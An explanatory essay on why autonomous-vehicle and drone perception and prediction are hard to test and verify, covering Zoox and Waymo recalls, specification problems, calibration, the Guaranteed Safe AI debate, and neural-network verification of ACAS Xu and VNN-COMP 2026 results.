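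An empty robotaxi run by Zoox, an Amazon company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the car was approaching slowly from the side. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would continue forward, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The other driver instead stopped to let the robotaxi pass.

Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, attributed the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could occur above 40 mph. Best-of-k scoring can hide this failure because it ignores the probabilities that a network assigns to its predicted paths. If the network predicts with near certainty that a car will continue, the planner may not leave room in case it stops.

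Braking for every possible movement would not be safe either. NHTSA determined that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Three caused injuries. Zoox described one case in which a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake ran into the back. It is unclear whether a bad forecast caused that braking, but collisions like this are a reason engineers don't program a car to stop whenever its predictions are uncertain.

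### A better-informed car that passed school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too soon. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December.

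According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, the company released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car moved off to clear the road.

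The car had usually responded to the bus correctly at first, so detection was not the main problem. The new forecasts triggered the behaviour, but the underlying fault was in planning, where the software prioritised getting out of the way over waiting for the lights to stop. Waymo reversed that priority. The company does not state whether the new forecasting method was more accurate overall. If it was, an improvement in forecasting exposed a bad planning rule. Either way, testing the forecasts alone would not have found that rule.

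Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, but no collisions. It finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo described its software updates in a letter of 5 November. Those five alone don't prove that the correction failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until twelve days after the letter.

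Human error was the immediate cause of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Supervision failed, but the car needed help only because its software had not determined the answer.

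NHTSA later opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Until NHTSA determines what caused the later incidents, there is no basis for blaming them on failures of prediction.

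### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The girl got out of a car waiting in a queue, went round its front and quickly crossed the road from between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling the other way at 17 mph, braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries. The speed at impact was under 6 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), which summarises a magazine article.

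Neither agency has blamed prediction, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its account omits when the car first detected the girl. If the queue of parked vehicles hid her until she stepped out, the software had no track of her and could not have forecast her movement. The car could still have driven more slowly in case a child appeared.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) set out to examine whether the car drove cautiously enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away.

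If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked steadily from the same place, equally hard, it would have stopped before reaching her. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow from speed $u$ to speed $v$ is proportional to $u^2 - v^2$. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 289 − 36 = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 225. This doesn't establish that 17 mph was negligent, and a human driver might well have been going faster.

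### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Judging by the companies' descriptions, several other recalls did not involve forecasting. Cruise's larger recall of November 2023, covering 950 units, concerned software that detects a collision after it happens, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Zoox issued two recalls for failures of detection or tracking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a stopped car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers software that might not detect heavy smoke. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described cars that detected a flooded lane and slowed but might not stop, which suggests a fault in planning.

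Counting recalls by cause would not show what share of failures come from prediction, because companies recall software after something has gone wrong in public or after talking to the regulator. One recall can also cover a single collision or dozens of violations.

Rates per mile can also mislead. Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, but its two collisions with the towed pickup involved the same tow truck on the same day, so two divided by 10 million miles would be a poor estimate of how often its forecasts fail. Mileage totals also combine many versions of the software. A release about ten weeks before the crash introduced Cruise's fault with articulated buses, and an update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so miles driven on earlier versions were no evidence about either fault.

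Comparisons with human drivers are more useful for judging overall safety. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The comparison is Waymo's own and covers crashes from every cause. A fleet with few crashes can still repeat a dangerous kind of mistake, as Waymo's did around school buses without hitting anyone. Waymo told NHTSA that it had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but its filing gives no figure. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

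Nobody could have foreseen the Tempe crash from Uber's earlier record either. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Investigators would have needed to know how many times a pedestrian had crossed in front of a test car away from a crosswalk, and how often the software had forecast the crossing correctly. The figure of 50,000 trips along the route doesn't include either number.

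## Why is it hard to state what a correct detection or prediction is?

After the Tempe crash, investigators could say that Uber's software should have forecast that Elaine Herzberg would keep walking across the road. It is much harder to state the right answer in advance for every scene a car or drone might meet. A test doesn't need such a general statement, because a person can label each test image, but a proof covers images that nobody has looked at, so it needs a definition of correctness that applies to all of them.

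### What a proof needs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system must have. A verification program then determines whether the system has that property in that environment. If it doesn't, the program usually produces a counterexample.

Seshia and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes automatically when a camera and a neural network detect an obstacle. The system model exists, since a trained network is a known formula, although theirs has up to 60 million parameters. The environment model and the property to verify are missing. A device driver in a computer has a fixed interface with its surroundings, so engineers can list everything that might happen to it. For a car in traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can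 list all the relevant variables, let alone how they will change. The property is also hard to state, because "detects pedestrians correctly" requires a mathematical definition of a pedestrian.

Machine learning normally uses labelled examples in place of a definition of the correct answer. But the number of possible greyscale images of the size ViSafe uses, with 256 levels per pixel, has about three million digits. Amazon's 3.3 million labelled images determine the correct answer for almost none of them.

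### "An aircraft is in this image"

Suppose an engineer tries the obvious requirement, that the network must report an aircraft if and only if the image contains one:

$$f(x) = 1 \iff x \in A$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, and $A$ is the set of images that contain an aircraft. A proof needs a definition of $A$ in terms of pixel values, and nobody has one.

She could base the requirement on where the aircraft is instead of what the image shows. The network would then have to report any aircraft within 525 metres and inside the camera's field of view. This version has a definite answer, because satellite navigation receivers on both aircraft can record where they were. But the intruder may be inside a cloud, and the network could then meet the requirement only by reporting an aircraft in every picture of a cloud.

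So the engineer adds a minimum size in pixels. If she picks 14 pixels because ViSafe can track aircraft of that size, her requirement only describes what the existing product does. She could instead work backwards from the time needed to manoeuvre, but the resulting requirement may be impossible to meet. With ViSafe's lens, for example, a drone half a metre across spans about 2 pixels at 525 metres.

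Size is not enough either, because haze reduces contrast without changing the number of pixels. If visibility is $V$, the standard distance at which about 5% of an object's contrast remains, then the share left at distance $d$ is roughly

$$e^{-3d/V}$$

Suppose an intruder 525 metres away spans 14 pixels and would look 40 grey levels darker than the sky in perfectly clear air. It would look 34 levels darker when visibility is 10 kilometres, 8 when visibility is 1 kilometre and less than 2 when visibility is 500 metres, but it would span 14 pixels in every case. The engineer could add a minimum contrast, but that is hard to define because a forest or a car park has no single background level to compare with, and a landing light may be bright while the rest of the aircraft is invisible.

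She also has to decide which objects count. Hot-air balloons don't look like aeroplanes, but she should include them because they accounted for more than half of the collisions that occurred without avoidance in Amazon's simulation. Birds are a harder case, because a gull with a 1.2-metre wingspan spans 14 pixels at 196 metres, the same as ViSafe's fast drone at 525 metres. If both appear as the same grey smudge, no network can tell them apart from that image alone, so the requirement has to accept either answer or call for an alarm in both cases.

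After enough such decisions, she has a definite requirement that the network report any airborne object more than a metre across that is within 525 metres, spans at least 14 pixels and differs from its surroundings by at least 10 grey levels. A simulator can check this requirement for each image it renders. A proof would still need a mathematical description of every image that meets those conditions. An object that narrowly fails to meet them can still hit the drone.

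### "This person intends to cross"

The engineer could check her aircraft requirement against recorded positions, but a pedestrian's intention can't be recorded that way. Raters for the PIE dataset judged which pedestrians wanted to cross, and most of the people they picked never crossed in front of the car.

An engineer can replace the intention with an action that can be scored, such as "the pedestrian enters the lane within three seconds". But someone who steps out after 3.1 seconds then counts as not crossing, although a car would need to slow for her too. A forecast that she will cross also counts as wrong if she meant to cross but changed her mind, perhaps because the car didn't slow down. Adding "if the car keeps its speed" deals with that last case, but then nobody can score the forecast if the car brakes.

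A forecast may also be a probability. If a network gives a 70% chance that a pedestrian will cross and she doesn't, the forecast could still have been right, because a 70% chance implies that people in her situation stay put three times in ten. A single outcome can't prove a forecast wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%.

### Checking many forecasts at once

Over many forecasts, the probabilities become testable. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among all the people to whom it gives a probability $p$, the share who cross is $p$:

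$$P(\text{crosses} \mid \text{forecast} = p) = p$$

If a network correctly gives each of 100 people a 70% chance of crossing, the number who cross should be between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time. A count of 50 would be strong evidence that the network is wrong.

Calibration is a good requirement because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone intended, but a network can meet it without being useful. About 28% of the people in PIE crossed in front of the car, so a program that gave everyone that probability of crossing would be perfectly calibrated on that dataset without using any images.

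The average can also hide a dangerous error. Suppose a network gives each of 800 adults and 200 children a 5% chance of crossing, and 8 of the adults and 42 of the children cross. The overall rate is 5%, as forecast, but the rate for children is 21%, more than four times the forecast. Engineers can check children separately, then children at night, then children at night near a school bus, but each narrower group has less data, and they may not think to check the group where the dangerous error occurs.

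Small probabilities are the hardest to check, and a car relies on them every time it drives past someone without slowing. It takes about 16,000 forecasts to distinguish a true rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 with a 5% chance of error either way. The result applies only while people and cars behave as they did in the data. A network calibrated on recordings of human drivers may lose its calibration once it controls the car, because pedestrians respond to what the car does.

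### Small changes that shouldn't matter

Much of the research on proofs about neural networks uses *local robustness*, a property that can be stated without defining an aircraft or a pedestrian. A network is locally robust at an image if it gives the same answer for every image that differs from that image by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ in each pixel. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, explain that researchers favour properties like this because stating them doesn't require characterising a whole set of images.

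Some networks can be proved robust, but a robust network can still be wrong. A network that never reports an aircraft is perfectly robust. A network that misses an aircraft in one image is also robust on that image if it still misses the aircraft after any small change. A proof for changes of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel also doesn't cover haze or a different background, which usually change many pixels by far more than that.

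The robustness requirement can contradict itself when the aircraft is faint. The intruder seen in 500-metre visibility differed from the sky by less than 2 grey levels. If the aircraft in that image is replaced by sky, an image halfway between the original and the edited version is within 1 grey level of both. If $\epsilon$ is 1 and the network correctly reports an aircraft in the original and none in the edited version, robustness requires it to report both an aircraft and no aircraft in the halfway image. No network can do that, so an engineer has to exclude faint aircraft or accept that the answer will change somewhere between the two images.

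### Letting a second network define the condition

Cheng and colleagues examined a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should steer towards. They tried to prove that this point is never far to the left when the road bends right, a property closer to what a driver would care about. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a second network to recognise it from the values in a late layer of the first.

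The proof covers only the layers after that point. It checks whether any combination of values within the range seen during training can make the second network output "bends right" while the first network's output would steer the car far left. While the car is driving, a monitor has to warn if the values leave that range, because the proof no longer applies.

Cheng and colleagues proved this property under those conditions. They couldn't prove the stronger property that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspect the network itself is at fault.

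The second network can also be wrong. If $\gamma$ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the second network fails to recognise it, the guarantee holds only with probability $1-\gamma$. When the condition is rare, this probability can be high even if the second network often misses the condition. Suppose a child is near the road in 1 image in 1,000, and the second network recognises only half of those images. Then $\gamma$ is 0.0005 and the guarantee holds with probability 99.95%, although the proof leaves out half of the images with a child in them.

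Some conditions can't be learned this way. The second network did little better than chance on "there is traffic in the next lane". The researchers think the Audi network discards information that isn't needed for steering, so its late layers no longer contain it. For aircraft detection the method would also be circular. The second network would have to learn "an aircraft is present", which is what the detector itself is meant to determine, so one detector would be the standard for another.

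### Specifying the outcome instead

Seshia and colleagues recommend starting from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. For example, engineers can require two aircraft to stay 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically, and can measure both distances, without defining what an aircraft looks like or what anyone intends. Engineers can then derive what the detector has to do. In the encounters that Smyers and colleagues simulated, a 100-foot climb had to start when the intruder was about 670 metres away, so the detector must report the intruder before then. Missing it at 5 kilometres does no harm if the detector finds it in later images soon enough.

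This removes the specification problem but makes the environment model more important. Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on how the intruder flies, how the weather affects the image, and how the detector responds to that image.

One way to build such a model is to allow everything that might happen, because a system that is safe against all of it is safe against whatever does happen. Seshia and colleagues warn that for vehicles like these, a model this broad produces too many false reports of danger to be useful. Suppose it allows a person standing a metre from the lane to step out at any moment at 2 metres per second. She can be in the lane within half a second. If the brakes also take half a second to respond, she can always step out late enough that the car can't stop and early enough to be in its way, so the car is judged unsafe at any speed, even walking pace.

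The alternative is to give each behaviour a probability, for example that one standing pedestrian in 10,000 steps out without looking. The car can then drive at a reasonable speed, but the proof depends on the accuracy of that number, which someone has to estimate from data. Seshia and colleagues therefore want the model to include the uncertainty in such estimates.

### Can anyone guarantee safety in the physical world?

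Researchers in AI safety disagree about a broader version of this problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee would rest on a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Seshia co-wrote the paper, and the proposal follows his advice to specify the whole vehicle when nobody can specify its object detector.

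For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules, and the world model would include the weather, other road users and people's goals. Monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still held and hand over to a backup system if they didn't. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing what each person might do and verifying the system against every possibility on the list, which would again have to include a pedestrian stepping out at any moment.

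Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that such proofs would apply only to a simplified picture of the world. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that its software would run correctly, but this did not prove that it would land. He also argues that a model would require impractically complete data about its starting conditions, and that any guarantee would hold only for short periods.

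Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as all its claims are true. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. This is a good answer where physics sets limits. If an intruder flies at no more than 60 metres per second, it will be within 600 metres of its present position in ten seconds, whatever its pilot intends.

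The answer works less well for cameras. A model that includes every image an aircraft might produce has to include an image of plain cloud, and no detector can be right about that image. Ammann's example of a useful approximation is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose developers trained it in a simulation that modelled the bat's soft rubber as three springs. She acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on that approximation's error, so the robot shows only that a rough model can work well, which is less than Dickson asked for.

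Dickson also attributes to the proposal a promise of zero failures, and here he goes too far. Martinez Suñe points out in reply that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow an upper bound on the chance of failure. But a bound requires knowing how often the world model is wrong. They give a simple case: if the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps stays safe with a probability of at least

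$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

At eight images a second, an hour has 28,800 steps. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe hour is only about 97%. Guaranteeing less than one failure in a million hours would require $\epsilon$ to be about 3.5 in 100 billion. Someone would have to establish that number for haze, birds and pedestrians by observation, with all the limits of testing, because no proof can supply it.

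Ammann relies on monitors to catch a model that has gone wrong. A guarantee that depends on assumptions is worth more if something checks them. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", but that is true only of an unconditional guarantee. However, a monitor that uses the same cameras as the detector can't easily notice an aircraft that the detector has missed. Her answer about short periods, which is to verify only that a backup controller could still recover after the next few steps, has the same problem, because a backup can't steer away from an intruder that neither system has detected.

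### A guarantee with its assumptions attached

Engineers can make a more modest safety case for driving. They can prove that the car's basic software is free of certain bugs and measure how often its sensors fail. They can then put a simple program between the neural network and the controls to block any action that breaks a fixed set of driving rules, such as responsibility-sensitive safety. This lets them argue that the car will not *cause* a crash, provided that the sensors fail no more often than measured and other people behave as assumed in the rules.

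This avoids the impossible demand that no collision ever happens, but it relies heavily on the assumptions, such as those about how sensors fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each once in $n$ times, both fail only once in $n^2$ times, and they suggest that this could apply to detecting objects with different sensors. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 10,000 times. But if fog is present 1% of the time, and each sensor then misses half of all pedestrians, independently of the other, both miss the same person about 25 times in 10,000, even though each still misses 1% overall.

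A guarantee depends even more on its assumptions about people. One that assumed pedestrians cross only at crosswalks would not have covered Herzberg. A car can follow its rules and still kill someone whom a careful driver would have avoided.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Ammann quotes, holds that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argues that a proof would require the system's uncertainty estimates to be perfect, even for things unlike anything its designers considered. This seems right as an objection to unconditional proof, but a proof with stated assumptions can still rule out some failures for certain, and engineers can use it to decide which conditions to monitor. A drone maker could prove that its controller keeps the aircraft apart whenever the detector reports an intruder at least 670 metres away, and then concentrate its testing on whether the detector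 reports intruders that early.

The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Both accept that a proof applies to a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Neither side expects a failure rate of zero. Ammann also concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. Predicting what one woman at a kerb will do as a car approaches is such a problem. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can build models that are broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. A reader commenting on Ammann's reply asked how one would do this for human psychology, which is the hardest case.

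Experiments could have helped to settle this, but one large source of them has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on the proposal. Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Ammann now directs it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it now concentrates on cybersecurity and has dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, though existing projects of that kind will run to completion. This leaves fewer chances to find out whether guarantees for physical systems work. The decision is not evidence that they failed, since in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the wider change of plan to unexpectedly fast progress in AI.

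## What can be proved about a neural network on its own?

A trained network is a fixed formula, so proving something about the network alone doesn't require a model of weather, traffic or human intentions. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a limit on the outputs, and a program determines whether any input in the range produces an output beyond the limit. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for a family of small networks that advise a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. They have also proved properties of image-processing networks, but only for much smaller images, and smaller changes to those images, than a real flight involves.

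### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers used a computer to score each possible turn in each situation in advance, which produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a thinned-out table with 120 million situations and five scores for each. That table still took up more than 2 gigabytes. They estimated that it had to shrink below 120 megabytes to run on computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new hardware would have been slow and expensive.

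The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the table. The usual squared-error formula worked badly because the best and second-best turns often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. They therefore increased the penalty for errors in the direction that could change the order. The network then reproduced 90% to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72% to 74% using squared error. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up the table, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders every second.

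Splitting the network solved the speed problem. Two of its seven inputs, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, take only nine and five values respectively. The researchers trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations, and the system runs only the one that applies. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

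In 10 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was 1.47 per 10,000 with the table and 1.45 with the final networks, so the compression did not make the system less safe on average. However, the networks are harder to check. A computer could go through the table's finite number of entries, but a network also produces outputs for every situation between those entries, and no number of simulated encounters can cover them all.

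### One property, in words and in symbols

*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have. The third is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The table gives the exact range of inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Range in the property |
|---|---|---|
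| $\rho$ | Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| $\theta$ | Direction of the intruder from the ownship's nose | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees either side) |
| $\psi$ | Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | At least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite) |
| $v_{\text{own}}$ | Speed of the ownship | At least 980 feet per second |
| $v_{\text{int}}$ | Speed of the intruder | At least 960 feet per second |

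In these networks the advisory with the lowest score wins. If $X$ is the set of all inputs in the table's ranges and $s$ stands for a score, the property is

$$s_{\text{clear}}(x) > \min\{s_{\text{weak left}}(x),\ s_{\text{weak right}}(x),\ s_{\text{strong left}}(x),\ s_{\text{strong right}}(x)\} \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Every term in the property is a number, so nobody has to define what an aircraft looks like. But the property covers only the last moment of an encounter. The aircraft approach each other at a speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship only about 7 metres sideways in that time. "Clear of conflict" would be the wrong advisory, but proving that the network never gives it does not prove that the aircraft miss each other. A proof that they do must cover the whole closed loop, including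 the advisories given earlier.

### How Reluplex looks for a counterexample

To prove the property, a verifier has to show that no input in $X$ breaks it.

Most of the arithmetic in a network is easy to analyse, because each unit starts by multiplying its inputs by fixed weights and adding them up. The difficulty comes from the next step, in which a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero:

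$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A unit is *active* if its sum is positive, in which case it outputs that sum unchanged, and *inactive* if it outputs zero. If we knew which units were active, we could write the network as a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, could then find a counterexample or show that none exists.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, though, and the active ones aren't known in advance. Trying every combination would mean solving $2^{300}$ problems, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

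The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of these combinations by putting off the choice between active and inactive for each unit. It starts with trial values that may break some of the rules, including the rule that a unit's output must equal the ReLU of its sum. It then repairs the broken rules one at a time. It *splits* a unit, trying the active and inactive cases separately, only after repairing that unit five times.

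Reluplex also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit could take. If a unit's sum must be positive, the unit is active and needs no split. The researchers often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the narrower ranges settled all the others.

The researchers ran 171 checks across all ten properties, each testing one property on one network. Of these, 130 ended in a proof, 36 ended in a counterexample, and 5 ran out of time. The checks took about 3 million splits. The property in the table held for all 42 networks they tested, and each check took 11 minutes on average. Another property, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took 4.6 days of computing, and 4 of its 45 checks didn't finish.

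Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 broke a property that the researchers later decided was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away, but the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the researchers accepted this. The last counterexample exposed a real fault, because the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

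Proofs also take much longer when they cover a wider range of inputs. In a separate test of local robustness around one situation, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in each input, but 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show why verifiers have to split. Let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

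and suppose that an engineer wants to prove that $y$ is never more than 1.5.

The quickest method, *interval bounds*, calculates the lowest and highest value of each part in turn. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so does $-x$. Each ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but don't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. The upper bound is too high because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 at the same time, although one needs $x = 1$ and the other $x = -1$.

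Splitting on the sign of $x$ solves this:

- If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $-x$ is never positive and the second ReLU is 0. The first lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 1.
- If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ is again at most 1.

The two cases cover the whole range, so $y$ is never more than 1 and the property holds.

Current verifiers combine splitting with a better kind of bound. Instead of two fixed numbers, they enclose each ReLU between straight lines. If a unit's sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

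$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, this gives $\text{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds the two lines, $x$ cancels and leaves $y \le 1$, so it doesn't need to split. Lines work better than intervals because they show how both units depend on the same input.

The lines still leave gaps. At $x = 0$ they allow a total of 1, although the true value of $y$ is 0. In a network with many layers these gaps build up, and the bounds on the output can become too loose to prove anything. The verifier then picks a unit that could be active or inactive, splits the problem into those two cases, and calculates tighter lines for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved the property for every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. This method is called *bound propagation with branching*, and it suits graphics cards because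 they can process many cases at once.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation with branching on a graphics card. Vibecheck came second. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written largely by an AI model from plain-language instructions.

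The ACAS Xu networks no longer challenge the best tools. The competition ran 186 checks of the same ten properties and allowed just under two minutes for each. Three tools settled all 186, including every check on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

A large number of parameters doesn't rule out a proof. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a benchmark that uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few units undecided.

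Proofs are harder when every pixel can change. Ladner and colleagues describe several classifiers for 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, whose developers had trained them in a way that makes proofs easier. One was built to tolerate changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. It classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that no such change would make the answer wrong for 66.0% of them. For a network of the same design built to tolerate 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

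Ordinary weather can change a distant aircraft's appearance in an image by more than 2 levels. For example, the intruder in the previous section lost 6 levels of contrast in 10-kilometre visibility.

Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer, or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and the winner once. There may be more errors, because on most problems a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. For instance, ACT, which gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, reported proofs of all 200 properties on a benchmark of image classifiers called vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 123. The benchmark excludes cases in which its designers found a counterexample, so its results can't show whether ACT's extra proofs are sound.

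### Why success with ACAS Xu doesn't carry over to cameras

An ACAS Xu network receives the distance and direction of the intruder as numbers, and the proofs assume these numbers are correct. If a camera system puts an intruder at 3,000 feet when it is at 1,600, the property in the table doesn't apply, because the network's input is outside the stated range. If the detector misses the intruder, the network can't give advice about it.

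Even with good sensors, a proof about one network doesn't settle what the aircraft will do. As Julian and colleagues explain, ACAS Xu deals with uncertain measurements by considering several possible positions for the intruder and averaging the scores. Suppose that it considers two equally likely positions, one slightly left of the nose and one slightly right, with these invented scores:

| Advisory | Intruder slightly left | Intruder slightly right | Average |
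|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Turn right | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Clear of conflict | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Clear of conflict" doesn't have the lowest score for either position, so the property holds for both. But it has the lowest average score, so the system would advise no turn. An engineer could try to prove a property of the average instead, but the verifier would then have to analyse two copies of the network at once. Guy Katz and colleagues tried proofs with two copies for a different purpose and succeeded only on small networks.

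A camera network is also much larger. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The detector that Smyers and colleagues trained has 11.2 million parameters, and a single ViSafe image has about 1.25 million pixels. An engineer can describe a whole class of encounters by choosing ranges for ACAS Xu's five inputs. Nobody can do the same with 1.25 million pixels, so researchers usually settle for proving local robustness around one image, which doesn't show that the network's answer for that image was right.

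### Attempts to verify object detectors

The competition includes a small object detector, a cut-down version of YOLOv2. It takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each of 169 cells. The property requires at least one box to still report the same object with enough confidence after any change to the pixels within a set limit. The best tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases (91.7%) and left the other six undecided.

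This is a good result for a detector, but it doesn't show that the same would hold for 92% of real images. Ladner and colleagues don't report the size of the permitted changes or how the 72 cases were chosen. Their figures for the size of the network can't be right. They list between 1 and 308 inputs, the entry for a different benchmark, but a colour image of this size has 8,112. A ViSafe image also has more than 460 times as many pixels as the images in this test. If it were shrunk to 52 pixels wide, an aircraft 14 pixels across would be about half a pixel across.

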